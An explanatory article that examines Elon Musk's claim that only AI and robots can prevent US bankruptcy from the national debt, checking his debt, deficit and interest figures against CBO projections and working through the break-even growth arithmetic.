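# Elon Musk's argument that only AI and robots can save the United States from its national debt

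## What Musk argued, and the budget terms needed to follow it

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, argues that only artificial intelligence and robots can save the United States from its national debt. He has said this publicly since at least September 2025, a few months after he left the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the federal cost-cutting effort he led early that year. He made the argument most explicitly in a podcast interview of 5 February 2026 with host Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, co-founder and president of the payments company Stripe.

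In his transcript, *Elon Musk*, Patel begins the exchange by reminding Musk of his prediction that AI and Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, will bring double-digit growth within a matter of years. Musk confirms that he means growth of the whole economy. Patel then asks what the point of the DOGE cuts was if so much growth is coming. The question is fair, because an economy that grows by 10 percent a year doubles in a little over seven years, which makes most spending cuts look minor.

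Musk replied that waste and fraud are bad in any case, and then turned to the debt. Interest on it, which he put at over a trillion dollars a year, exceeds the military budget. He had hoped that giving some of his time might "slow down the bankruptcy of the United States" for long enough that AI and robots could help solve the problem. He then corrected himself, saying that AI and robots were "the only thing that could solve the national debt" and that without them the country was "1000% going to go bankrupt". This is a much stronger claim. It is hard to dispute that faster growth would make the debt easier to carry, but Musk's corrected claim implies that no tax or spending decision by Congress could solve the problem.

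Patel also asked why, if AI is what counts, Musk had not used his position in government to try to remove the obstacles to it, such as the tariffs on components and the slow permits he had complained about earlier in the interview. "I'm not the president," Musk answered, and he described how hard it is to cut even obvious waste, because the people who lose the money complain. This may explain what he did in 2025, but it doesn't answer Patel's objection, since bringing the growth forward would serve the same purpose as delaying bankruptcy.

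### Five claims in one answer

Musk's answer runs together several claims that call for different kinds of evidence. Set out separately, they are:

1. On its present path, the debt will bankrupt the United States.
2. AI and robots will make the economy grow fast enough, and soon enough, to prevent this.
3. That growth will repair the federal budget.
4. Nothing else will.
5. The DOGE cuts bought useful time.

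The conclusion that only AI and robots can save the country depends on the first four claims. The claim about the cuts is independent of those four, since Musk could be right or wrong about AI whether or not DOGE achieved anything.

Musk does not define bankruptcy in the interview. An outright default is less likely because the United States borrows in its own currency and its central bank can buy government bonds, as Fortune noted in its report of the exchange. The next section covers whether "bankruptcy" fits some other kind of crisis.

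Musk moves from growth to budget repair in a single step, but the two need separate treatment. The Treasury collects taxes on parts of GDP, and it pays out benefits and interest that may also rise as the economy grows. Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan in October 2025, according to Speak AI's *#2404*, a machine transcript of the episode, that the economy must grow at a rate that lets the country "pay off our debt". That goal is far stricter than the usual one among economists, who mostly ask whether the debt has stopped growing faster than the economy. Musk also sees obstacles to growth. He told Patel that electricity is the limiting factor for AI over the next year, and chips over the next three to four.

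"Nothing else will" could be a claim about arithmetic or about politics, and Musk's own numbers suggest it is about politics. When Rogan asked what he could have saved with "godlike" power, Musk said he could probably cut the federal budget in half. He told Patel that the government spends $7.5 trillion a year, so halving that would save $3.75 trillion, well over the roughly $2 trillion he says it borrows each year. Musk thinks a democratic country cannot make such cuts, or in his phrase cannot go "full Genghis Khan". He may well be right, but that is a forecast about voters and Congress. It also has to cover tax increases, which he did not discuss with Patel when he ruled out every other remedy.

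The claim about time has a logic that is easy to write down. Let *B* be the date at which the country would have gone bankrupt without the cuts, *A* the date at which AI-driven growth arrives in sufficient strength, and *d* the delay that the cuts produced. The cuts saved the country only if

*B* < *A* ≤ *B* + *d*.

The delay saves the country only if growth arrives after bankruptcy would otherwise have come, but no later than *B* + *d*. In November 2025, Musk told the Indian investor and podcaster Nikhil Kamath that the output of goods and services would outgrow the money supply in about three years, which would be around the end of 2028 (transcript by The Singju Post). If that is roughly the date *A*, the cuts were decisive only if bankruptcy would otherwise have come by then. On a weaker reading, every dollar the government did not borrow leaves a slightly smaller debt for later growth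 to deal with. That holds whatever the dates, but it is a much smaller benefit than keeping the country solvent until growth arrives.

### The budget terms

The **deficit** is the amount by which federal spending exceeds revenue in one year. In the Kamath interview, Musk puts it at roughly $2 trillion. The **primary deficit** is the deficit without interest payments. Interest is the part of the problem Musk talks about most, and he puts it at about $1 trillion a year. If that is right, the primary deficit is also about $1 trillion, and the government would still have to borrow about that much each year if all its existing debt vanished overnight.

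Two measures of the debt are in common use. **Gross debt** is everything the federal government owes, including what it owes its own trust funds, such as Social Security's. Most headlines use this figure, which Fortune gave as $38.5 trillion in February 2026. It has kept rising, and according to Life.ru's *Искусственный интеллект против триллионов долга* (2026), a Russian news report from December, it could reach the legal borrowing limit of $41.1 trillion as early as February 2027. **Debt held by the public** is the part that investors, foreign governments and the Federal Reserve own. Economists use this measure because it leaves out what one arm of the government owes another.

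The size of a debt is hard to judge without knowing the borrower's income. The **debt ratio** is debt held by the public divided by GDP, the value of everything the economy produces in a year. The US ratio is now around 100 percent.

**Net interest** is the interest the government pays to holders of its debt outside the government, minus the interest it receives. It is smaller than the total interest bill, which also includes interest credited to the trust funds. *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’* (Pringle, 2025) puts that total at $1.22 trillion for fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. Musk does not say which of the two he means when he compares interest with the military budget.

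**Real growth** is GDP growth with inflation removed, and **nominal growth** is GDP growth in current dollars. If real growth is 2 percent and prices rise by 3 percent, nominal growth is about 5 percent. The Treasury mostly owes fixed sums of dollars, so the debt ratio depends on nominal growth. Musk did not say whether his "double digit" forecast was for real or nominal growth, and the difference could be large because he also expects AI to make prices fall.

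Suppose the debt held by the public and GDP are each $30 trillion, and the government runs a $2 trillion deficit over the next year, bringing the debt to $32 trillion. If nominal GDP grows 5 percent that year, to $31.5 trillion, the debt ratio rises from 100 to about 102 percent. If it grows 10 percent, to $33 trillion, the ratio falls to 97 percent, even though the government has borrowed just as much and repaid nothing. This effect of growth is the sound core of Musk's argument. The example assumes that faster growth doesn't change the deficit or interest rates, and much of the dispute is about whether that assumption holds.

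Forecasts of AI's effect on growth are usually given in terms of productivity. **Labor productivity** is output per hour worked. **Total factor productivity (TFP)**, the usual measure of technical progress, is output per unit of labor and capital combined. Musk is counting on both more robots and better AI, which can affect TFP differently. If a factory installs a thousand more robots of the same kind, its output can rise with no gain in TFP because its capital has grown too. A better AI model raises TFP if it gets more work out of the same machines and people.

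The "present path" in the first of the five claims needs a definition independent of Musk. The Congressional Budget Office (**CBO**) makes the nonpartisan projections that Congress uses, and its **baseline** projects the budget assuming current law does not change.

### How the claim developed

Musk expressed concern about the debt publicly before he offered AI as the remedy. In February 2024 he posted that the growth of the national debt "is unsustainable". Fortune (2024) reported that he was responding to Treasury figures that showed $357 billion of interest against $283 billion of military spending. He told Rogan that the comparison between interest and military spending had been one of his wake-up calls, and he repeated it to Kamath and to Patel. In June 2025, after he had left Washington, he attacked President Trump's main spending bill over the debt, as Pringle (2025) reported in *Musk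 is on a national debt crusade after slamming Trump’s spending bill*.

By September, Musk had concluded that the government is essentially unfixable and that the country faces ruin unless AI and robots deal with the debt, according to WordSpike's *Elon Musk on DOGE, Optimus, Starlink Smartphones, Evolving with AI* (2025), a machine-generated summary of his interview on the All-In podcast.

The Rogan interview of 31 October 2025 is the most useful of the early statements because Musk explained how the cuts and the technology fit together. He said that even with all the savings, "you're only delaying the day of reckoning". Cutting waste and fraud would give the country "a longer runway", he argued, but only AI and robotics could get it out of the debt crisis. He also mentioned the aging population, citing a warning on the Social Security website that the program would have to start reducing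 payments in about 2032. A month later, on Kamath's podcast, he was slightly more guarded. He said AI and robotics at very large scale were "pretty much the only thing" that would solve the debt crisis, as Pringle quotes him, and that interest payments would keep rising in the short term.

When Patel asked his question in February 2026, Musk already had an answer. He saw the cuts as a way to give the country more time until AI and robots could solve the debt problem.

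Eight months later, Musk's emphasis had shifted. *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt* (Stan, 2026) relays remarks he made to his biographer Walter Isaacson for a new podcast, *The Builders*. Axios obtained the remarks before the first episode. "We're not gonna solve it by trying to save our way there," Musk said. He said almost nobody in power wanted to cut spending, though cuts could happen if Trump made them his main goal. He also thought he should have returned to working on AI sooner.

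Musk had told Rogan a year earlier that savings could not solve the debt, so his October remarks are not quite a reversal. But the reported remarks leave out his reason for making the savings anyway. In February he considered his months at DOGE well spent because they lengthened the runway, whereas by October he saw some of them as time taken from AI, which is close to what Patel had been suggesting. His concession about Trump also softens his claim that nothing else will work, since it makes one president's priorities the obstacle to cuts.

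At Tesla's annual shareholder meeting in Austin on 3 December 2026, Musk said that the only way out of the debt was probably a combination of superintelligent software and robotics, Life.ru reports. This was a weaker claim than his "1000%". He dropped the qualifier in an interview with the podcaster Tim Pool, released late on 6 December, saying that the only alternative to "superintelligence robots" was bankruptcy and "total societal collapse". *Elon Musk Claims Only 'Superintelligence Robots' Can Prevent 'Total Societal Collapse'* (Welch, 2026) reports that he extended this prediction to other countries.

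In the Pool interview, Musk also gave a new argument that saving cannot work. Previty (2026), in *Elon Musk Claims 'Superintelligence Robots' Could Save U.S. From 'Total Societal Collapse'*, quotes him as saying that benefits for the old would be enough to bankrupt the country "even if you eliminated all waste and fraud". He pointed to low birth rates and aging populations in Japan, South Korea and Hong Kong. This is a better argument than the one about politicians who will not cut spending, but it is hard to reconcile with his estimate in the same interview that waste and fraud total about $2 trillion a year, roughly the whole deficit. If that estimate were right, eliminating waste and fraud would balance the budget today, and the case for bankruptcy would depend entirely on how fast the cost of those benefits grows.

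Musk's change from "AI" to "superintelligence" probably means less than it seems to. Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and Previty notes that Musk took up the new term and announced that SpaceX's AI division would change its name to match. Musk told Pool that there could be billions of robots within 10 to 15 years, a forecast that 金融界's *马斯克抛出六大预言* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, includes alongside his remarks on the debt. If the rescue depends on that many robots, it would come in the late 2030s, long after the date he gave Kamath for output to overtake the money supply, and how the country will last until then is a more pressing question than he now makes it sound.

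Musk sells both AI and robots, the two things he says the country cannot do without. SpaceX has an AI division, and Tesla is preparing to make its Optimus robot in large numbers, with a first production line that he said could make a million a year. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Nutso Comments on US National Debt & Robots* (2026) set his debt warning beside that plan and asked who would buy all the robots. His commercial interest is a good reason to discount his confidence, especially about dates and the size of future growth, where listeners have little to go on except his word. It has no bearing on the deficit or the debt ratio, which anyone can look up. It also does not show that he is insincere, since someone who believed his argument would presumably build robots too.

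## Checking his figures on debt, interest and bankruptcy

Most of Musk's budget figures are right, or were a little high when he gave them and have since become accurate. Gross debt was about $38.5 trillion when he spoke to Patel in February 2026. Debt held by the public was $31.1 trillion on 26 February, according to CEIC's *United States Daily Treasury Statement*, which reproduces the Treasury's daily figures. Gross debt passed $40 trillion in August, according to CBS News' *National debt tops $40 trillion after doubling in less than a decade*. By 24 November it was $40.79 trillion, including $32.95 trillion held by the public, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury reports federal debt at $40.79 trillion on Nov. 24* (2026). Debt held by the public grew by about $1.8 trillion in the nine months after the interview, or more than $6.5 billion a day.

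Musk says the government spends $7.5 trillion a year and borrows about $2 trillion of it. In fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, it spent $7.40 trillion and collected $5.40 trillion. The deficit of $1.99 trillion was the third largest ever, as BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) reports from Treasury data. The deficit a year earlier was $1.78 trillion, so Musk was rounding up by about $220 billion when he first used the $2 trillion figure. *After a summer of reorganizing public debt* (Pringle, 2026) reports a deficit of $409 billion for October, the first month of the new fiscal year, which is $125 billion more than in the previous October.

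### Interest and military spending

Whether interest costs "over a trillion dollars" depends on whether one counts net interest or gross interest, which includes interest paid to the trust funds. In its monthly reports, CBO uses a third measure, net interest on the public debt, which excludes both interest paid to the trust funds and interest unrelated to Treasury securities. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) explains that the second exclusion usually makes this measure larger than net interest.

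| Billions of dollars | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross interest | 1,216 | 1,360 |
| Net interest on the public debt | 1,028 | about 1,140 |
| Net interest | 970 | 1,050 |

The gross figure for 2025 comes from CME Group. *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day* (Ma, 2026) gives both the gross and net figures for 2026. The middle figure for 2026 was calculated using the 11 percent rise that *Federal budget deficit hits $2T as national debt costs surge* (Revell, 2026) reports from CBO. Fiscal 2025 was the latest full year when Musk spoke. For that year, he was right on two of the measures and about 3 percent too high on net interest, the measure CBO uses in its long-range projections. All three passed $1 trillion in fiscal 2026.

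His comparison with the military also holds if both are measured by payments. The Defense Department spent $868 billion on military activities in fiscal 2025, by CBO's count, and even net interest was about $100 billion more. Interest also exceeds defense in the national accounts, where *Without AI and Robots, We're Totally Screwed* (Lange, 2026) found federal interest running at $1.28 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2026, against $949 billion for defense consumption.

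Musk also told Patel that the military budget is a trillion dollars, which is closer to what Congress provides than to what the military spends in a year. Regular defense appropriations for 2025 came to $904 billion, and that July's tax and spending law brought the total to $1.1 trillion, according to CBO. The department spends this money over several years. Of the measures of interest, only gross interest exceeded the full $1.1 trillion. If Congress grants the President's request of $1.5 trillion for 2027, defense funding will exceed even 2026's gross interest, without any improvement in the debt.

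The comparison between interest and defense spending is also a poor gauge of danger because defense took only 2.9 percent of GDP in 2025, matching the lowest share in CBO's data, which begin in 1962. Interest overtook military spending partly because military spending had fallen relative to the economy. The share of federal revenue that goes to interest is more informative, because it measures how much of its income the government has already committed. The House Budget Committee's *CBO Baseline February 2026* puts that share at 9 percent in 2021 and 19 percent in 2026, rising to 26 percent in 2036 on CBO's projections.

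### Where the debt is heading under current law

CBO published its baseline on 11 February 2026, six days after the interview. It projected that debt held by the public would rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036. Deficits from 2027 to 2036 would total $24.4 trillion, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). The committee, which campaigns for smaller deficits, notes that the debt ratio would pass its 1946 record of 106 percent by 2030 and reach 175 percent in 2056. American Action Forum's *CBO projects troubling long term budget outlook* puts the 2056 deficit at 9.1 percent of GDP, compared with an average of 3.8 percent over the past 50 years.

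Aging and health care account for most of the growth in spending other than interest. Social Security and the health programs cost 11.2 percent of GDP in 2025, and CBO expects them to cost 12.5 percent in 2036, as more people retire and care becomes more expensive. CBO still expects the primary deficit, which excludes interest, to shrink from 2.6 percent of GDP in 2026 to 2.1 percent in 2036, mainly because it projects that discretionary spending, the part Congress votes on each year, will fall from 5.9 to 4.8 percent of GDP. That would be far below the 50-year average of 7.8 percent, and Congress may not hold spending that low.

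Interest therefore accounts for the whole projected rise in the deficit over the decade. Net interest more than doubles, from $970 billion in 2025 to $2.1 trillion in 2036, and the House committee calculates that 66 cents of every dollar borrowed will go to interest. This complicates Musk's remark to Pool that benefits for the old would be enough to bankrupt the country. Those benefits help keep the primary deficit from closing, but interest on old and new debt pushes up the total deficit until 2036. Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook* notes that primary deficits persist even though the projections assume nearly full employment, when a government would normally borrow less.

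The largest recent change is the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the July 2025 tax law that Musk attacked after leaving Washington. CBO estimates that it adds $4.7 trillion to deficits through 2035, counting interest and its effects on the economy. Tighter immigration policy adds another $0.5 trillion. CBO expected the new tariffs to reduce deficits by $3.0 trillion, almost two-thirds of the tax law's cost.

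Nine days after CBO published the baseline, the Supreme Court ruled against many of those tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (cited in CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for March 2026*, 2026). The Treasury had to refund $145 billion during the fiscal year. In July it refunded more than it collected, so the Treasury Department's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) shows customs receipts of minus $9 billion for that month. Net tariff income for fiscal 2026 was about $173 billion. CBO had projected $421 billion for 2027, and how much of that is permanently lost depends on what other tariffs the administration can impose.

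The tariff refunds have already increased the deficit. CBO had projected a deficit of $1.85 trillion for fiscal 2026, and the actual deficit was about $140 billion higher. Spending was slightly below the projection, but revenue fell short by almost $200 billion, mostly because of the refunds. Before the ruling, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget had estimated that debt could reach 131 percent of GDP in 2036 instead of 120 percent if the tariffs were lost and Congress made the law's temporary tax cuts permanent and restored expired health insurance subsidies. The loss of the tariffs therefore accounts for only part of the gap.

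The war with Iran began at the end of February and had cost the Defense Department about $38 billion by 1 August, CBO estimated in a letter quoted in Econbrowser's *CBO on Iran War Costs* (2026). Each further month at the summer's intensity would add $2 billion to $3 billion. Even a full year at that pace would be small beside a $2 trillion deficit. The war matters more because of higher oil prices, which raise inflation and therefore the interest the Treasury has to pay.

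Interest rates have moved much further from the baseline than the direct cost of the war has. In *By the Numbers* (2026), CBO projects that the yield on 10-year Treasury notes will average 4.1 percent in 2026 and later rise to 4.4 percent. The actual yield was 5.24 percent on 1 October. According to Xinhua's *Iran war costs U.S. 38 bln USD, says U.S. Congressional Budget Office* (2026), CBO expects war-driven inflation to raise the rate on three-month Treasury bills by nearly 0.2 percentage points in 2026 and by less than 0.1 points in early 2027. In early October that rate was about 0.95 points above the baseline. If CBO is right, most of the rise has other causes and may not end with the war.

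Higher rates reach the budget quickly because about a third of the debt held by the public, more than $10 trillion, matures within a year and has to be refinanced. CBO estimates that keeping rates half a point above its baseline through 2036 would add nearly $2 trillion to deficits, and a point and a half would add $6 trillion. Debt in 2036 would then be between 124 and 133 percent of GDP, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Finds Rising Rates Could Explode the Debt* (2026). If rates gradually rose to one point above the baseline, debt would reach 222 percent of GDP in 2056 instead of 175, according to a separate CBO letter cited in *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026), a press release from the Senate Budget Committee's Democrats.

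Musk predicts bankruptcy "without" AI, but CBO's baseline already includes a modest contribution from AI. CBO assumes that the spread of generative AI will make productivity grow faster, and it still projects real growth of only 1.8 percent a year after 2026. A projection with no AI at all would be somewhat worse.

### What "bankrupt" could mean

Bankruptcy is a legal procedure for settling debts that the debtor cannot pay. American law provides it for people, companies and cities, but not for the federal government. The government also cannot run out of money in the way a company can, because it borrows in its own currency. For Musk's use of the word to make sense, it has to refer to some other event, and it could refer to several.

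The most literal is a default that the government chooses. Congress sets a legal limit on the debt, which it raised from $36.1 trillion to $41.1 trillion in July 2025, according to the Treasury Department's *Notes to the FY 2025 Financial Statements* (2026). In late November 2026, gross debt was about $0.3 trillion below the limit. When the debt reaches the limit, the Treasury can keep paying for some months through accounting measures, as it did from January to July 2025. If Congress still refused to raise the limit then, the Treasury would miss payments even though investors were willing to lend. Faster growth would do little to prevent such a default, because the cause would be a vote in Congress. Congress could also change the terms of existing debt, as it did in 1933, when it cancelled the right of some bondholders to demand payment in gold.

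The government could instead pay in full with money that buys less. If prices rose 10 percent more than investors expected, the real value of $33 trillion of debt would fall by about $3 trillion. This works only on debt that investors have already bought at a fixed rate. Investors who refinance the $10 trillion maturing within a year would ask for higher interest at once, and Social Security benefits rise with prices automatically. Ma reports that the Treasury has been issuing more short-term debt and retiring long-term bonds, which leaves it less able to inflate its debt away and more exposed to a rise in rates.

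A quieter method, which economists call financial repression, is to make investors hold the debt at a low rate. Regulators can require banks, insurers or pension funds to own more government bonds, or the central bank can hold yields down. From 1942 to 1951 the Federal Reserve kept long-term Treasury yields at or below 2.5 percent, while prices rose much faster just after the war. Bondholders received every dollar they were owed, but inflation eroded a good part of the value of their savings. Low rates and inflation, along with economic growth and nearly balanced budgets, helped bring the debt ratio down from its 1946 peak.

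A sudden rise in yields is closer to what people imagine when they hear that a country is going bankrupt. Investors lose confidence and demand more interest, which increases the deficit and worries them further. Ma reports that Maya MacGuineas, who heads the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, described this loop in September 2026 and warned that "eventually, the whole thing could come crashing down". Britain, which also borrows in its own currency, had a brief version in September 2022, when the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Yields on 30-year bonds jumped by more than a percentage point within days, and the Bank of England stepped in to buy bonds. Britain did not default, but it lost control of its budget policy for a time, and within weeks the government had abandoned most of the tax cuts and the prime minister had resigned.

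CBO's baseline projects none of these events, but interest gradually takes a larger share of revenue and leaves less for everything else. Net interest would be almost double defense spending by 2036 and would pass Social Security in 2048 to become the largest item in the budget. Social Security's retirement fund runs out in 2032, in line with the date Musk gave Rogan, and under current law benefits would then have to fall by an average of 28 percent. CBO's baseline assumes that benefits are still paid in full. If they were cut, debt in 2036 would be $3.4 trillion lower, and retirees rather than holders of Treasury bonds would bear the loss.

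### How much debt is too much

No one has found a debt ratio at which a crisis becomes certain, and CBO has long said that it cannot identify one. The best-known attempt for the United States is *When Does Federal Debt Reach Unsustainable Levels?* (2023), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. It estimated that debt held by the public cannot exceed about 200 percent of GDP and that the country had about 20 years to change course. After that, according to the paper, no tax increase or spending cut could prevent the government from defaulting, either openly or through inflation.

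The estimate rests on a simulation of the whole economy, in which government debt competes with private investment for a limited pool of savings. As the debt grows, interest rates rise and investment falls, until no believable change in taxes or spending could stabilize the debt. The group dismisses the comparison with Japan, whose debt is larger relative to its economy, arguing that Japanese households save much more. It calls its 20-year estimate a best case because it assumes investors will keep believing that Congress will act in time. If they stopped, the trouble would come sooner, at a debt ratio the model cannot predict.

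In CBO's baseline, debt reaches 175 percent in 2056, so it stays below a 200 percent limit for the next 30 years. With interest rates one point higher, it passes 200 percent some years before then. Rates are now about that much higher, so the second projection deserves more attention than it did in February. The 200 percent limit is a rough guide, because no country has tested it under American conditions, and the actual limit could plausibly be 20 or 30 percentage points higher or lower.

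The credit rating agencies are less alarmed than Musk. S&P lowered the government's rating from the highest grade to the second-highest in 2011, Fitch did the same in 2023, and Moody's followed in May 2025. The agencies give the second-highest grade to borrowers they consider very unlikely to default. S&P and Fitch gave much weight to the fights in Congress over the debt limit, while Moody's stressed the growth of debt and interest. The downgrades support Musk's view that the budget has been getting worse under both parties, but they don't support a prediction of bankruptcy.

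It is fair to take Musk's "1000%" as "certainly". If tax and spending laws stay as they are and growth stays near 2 percent, the debt will almost certainly keep rising faster than the economy. But CBO projects the budget on unchanged law so that Congress can see what it would have to change, and Congress has decades of warning. Musk would be right only if Congress ignored that warning until the markets forced it to act, and if the outcome were worse than reduced benefits or a period of inflation. That is possible, and higher interest rates have made it more likely than it looked when he spoke. But on the published projections the limit lies somewhere around the 2050s, long after the end of 2028, the date by which he told Kamath that output would overtake the money supply. An earlier crisis would have to come from a loss of confidence, whose timing nobody knows how to predict, or from a refusal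 by Congress to raise the debt limit, which robots could not prevent.

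## How fast the economy must grow to stop the debt rising

Musk told Rogan that growth should let the country pay off its debt, and he told Patel that AI and robots could solve it. "Solving" the debt can mean paying it off, reducing the ratio of debt to GDP, or holding that ratio steady. These goals require very different amounts of growth, and paying off the debt also requires budget surpluses.

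Economic growth makes a surplus easier to reach, but the government would still have to run surpluses to pay off the debt. Debt held by the public was about $32 trillion at the end of fiscal 2026. Clearing it over 30 years would take a surplus of about $1.1 trillion every year, and the government currently runs a deficit of $2 trillion. The United States has paid off its debt only once, in 1835 under President Andrew Jackson, and it was borrowing again within a few years.

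The debt-to-GDP ratio can fall without any repayment. Between 1946 and 1974 it dropped from 106 percent to about 23 percent, even though the debt rose from $242 billion to $344 billion, because GDP grew more than sixfold, partly through inflation.

Holding the ratio steady is the test economists usually apply, and it is the least demanding of the three because the debt can keep growing as long as GDP grows at the same pace. A government never has to pay off all its debt, since it can refinance old bonds for as long as lenders expect it to afford the interest. Its ability to pay depends on tax revenue, which roughly follows GDP. *Why the National Debt Matters More Than It Used To*, from the Center for American Progress, points out that if the ratio rises forever, so does the share of national income that goes to interest. At some point lenders will refuse to keep lending or taxpayers will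 refuse to keep paying. The Joint Economic Committee of Congress, in *FY2027 Views and Estimates*, urges lawmakers to stabilize the ratio within ten or twenty years.

The test does not specify which ratio to hold. Alan Auerbach and William Gale, who wrote the Brookings outlook, calculate that keeping debt at 99 percent of GDP in 2056 would require permanent tax increases or spending cuts worth 2.33 percent of GDP, starting in 2027. Letting debt rise to 150 percent would require only 0.77 percent. The Center for American Progress prefers that the ratio fall somewhat in good years, because recessions push it up again. A steady ratio in a year of low unemployment is therefore a minimum, and Musk presumably means more than that by "solve".

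### The debt equation

The debt at the end of next year equals this year's debt, plus a year's interest on it, plus next year's primary deficit. If *D* is the debt, *r* the average interest rate the government pays on it and *P* the primary deficit in dollars, then

*D*₁ = *D*₀ × (1 + *r*) + *P*₁.

GDP, written *Y*, grows at the nominal rate *g*, so *Y*₁ = *Y*₀ × (1 + *g*). Dividing the debt by GDP gives the debt ratio, *b*:

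*b*₁ = *b*₀ × (1 + *r*) / (1 + *g*) + *p*,

where *p* is the primary deficit as a share of GDP. Interest enlarges the old debt, growth shrinks it relative to the economy, and the primary deficit adds new debt on top. Growth has to be nominal here because the interest rate is nominal too. Taking inflation out of both would give the same answer.

The equation leaves out a few small items, such as the student loans that the Treasury finances by borrowing. In CBO's projection for 2026, these items add about $70 billion to the debt beyond the deficit. Otherwise the equation matches the real budget closely, as it did in fiscal 2026. The year began with a debt ratio of 99.4 percent. According to Ma (2026), in *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%*, nominal GDP then grew by about 6 percent. The average interest rate was about 3.4 percent, and the deficit without interest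 was $940 billion, or 2.9 percent of GDP. The equation uses these figures to give a ratio of 99.9 percent at the end of the year. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) puts the ratio at 100 percent.

### The break-even growth rate

The ratio holds steady when *b*₁ equals *b*₀. Solving for growth gives the break-even rate:

*g* = (1 + *r*) / (1 − *p*/*b*) − 1.

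The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects debt of 101 percent of GDP and a primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP for 2026. The government pays different rates on thousands of separate securities, so the average interest rate has to be calculated. Auerbach and Gale divide the year's net interest by the sum of the debt at the end of the previous year and half of the primary deficit, since the government borrows that money gradually over the year. With CBO's figures, $1,039 billion divided by $30,579 billion gives 3.4 percent. The Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower debt, also cites a CBO figure of 3.4 percent for 2025.

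With those inputs, the ratio holds steady if nominal GDP grows by 6.1 percent a year. If inflation is 2 percent, this means real growth of about 4 percent. For example, in an economy with a GDP of $100 and a debt of $101, interest raises the debt to $104.40. GDP grows to $106.10, and a primary deficit of 2.6 percent of that adds about $2.80 to the debt. This brings the debt to $107.20, which is again 101 percent of GDP.

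Using the final results for fiscal 2026 would raise the break-even rate slightly, to 6.5 percent nominal or 4.4 percent real, because the primary deficit was larger than CBO had projected. But the $145 billion of tariff refunds was larger than that excess. Without the refunds, the primary deficit would have been about 2.5 percent of GDP, so 2.6 percent is still a reasonable figure to use.

CBO projects real growth of 1.8 percent a year after 2026, less than half the break-even rate. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056* (2026) also projects 1.8 percent for the next decade, then 1.6 percent in the second decade and 1.3 percent in the third, as the population ages and almost stops growing. U.S. growth last averaged 4 percent over a decade in the 1960s.

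Nominal growth in fiscal 2026 was close to the break-even rate, so the ratio of debt to GDP barely moved despite a $2 trillion deficit. Only about 2 percentage points of that growth were real. The rest was inflation, which helps only until the Treasury has to refinance its debt at higher interest rates.

### When interest outpaces growth

The gap between nominal growth (*g*) and the interest rate (*r*) determines how large a primary deficit the country can run without raising the debt-to-GDP ratio. If *g* is 3.8 percent and *r* is 3.4 percent, existing debt shrinks slightly relative to the economy. A primary deficit of 0.4 percent of GDP would then keep the ratio steady, but the actual primary deficit is more than six times as large.

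Even that small allowance is due to disappear. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Projects Possible Debt Spiral, as R Exceeds G* reports that CBO projects the interest rate will equal nominal growth in 2031, at about 3.8 percent. By 2056, CBO projects interest at 4.2 percent and growth at 3.5 percent. When interest exceeds growth, a country has to run a primary surplus to stop the debt ratio rising. The committee puts the necessary surplus at 0.7 percent of GDP, which is right for a debt of about 100 percent of GDP. For the 175 percent that CBO projects for 2056, the equation gives 1.2 percent.

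The break-even growth rate is sensitive to both the primary deficit and the interest rate:

| Primary deficit (% of GDP) | Average interest rate (%) | Break-even nominal growth (%) | Break-even real growth with 2% inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 2.6 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| 3.6 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| 2.6 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| 3.6 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 6.1 |

Raising either the primary deficit, as a share of GDP, or the average interest rate on the debt by one percentage point raises the necessary growth rate by about one point. Both increases are plausible. Auerbach and Gale expect a primary deficit of 3.1 percent of GDP in 2036 if Congress makes the temporary tax cuts permanent and maintains government services, compared with CBO's figure of 2.1 percent. Treasury yields are already about a point above CBO's February projections, but the average rate on the debt will take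 years to catch up because only new and refinanced debt carries the higher rate.

The top row matters for Musk's claim that only AI and robots can work. With no primary deficit, real growth of 1.4 percent would be enough at today's average interest rate, and CBO already expects more than that. The country could therefore in principle stabilize its debt by closing its primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP, by more than doubling its growth rate, or by some of each.

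A larger debt does not by itself raise the break-even growth rate. That rate rises with the primary deficit as a share of the debt, and a given deficit is a smaller share of a larger debt. On CBO's figures, the break-even rate is still about 5.9 percent nominal in 2036 and 5.5 percent in 2056, despite higher interest rates. If AI-driven growth came ten years late, it would not have to be any faster to stop the debt-to-GDP ratio rising. But the ratio would stop at 120 percent, and each extra percentage point of interest would then cost 1.2 percent of GDP a year once it applied to the whole debt.

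### Why published estimates differ

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that with 3 percent growth "we grow our way out of this". CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, gave a much higher figure at a Federal Reserve conference in October, as Ma (2026) reports in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*. Assuming interest rates of 4 to 5 percent, Swagel estimated that the country would need nominal growth of 7 to 8 percent, or real growth of 5 to 6 percent, though he warned that he was doing the arithmetic on the fly.

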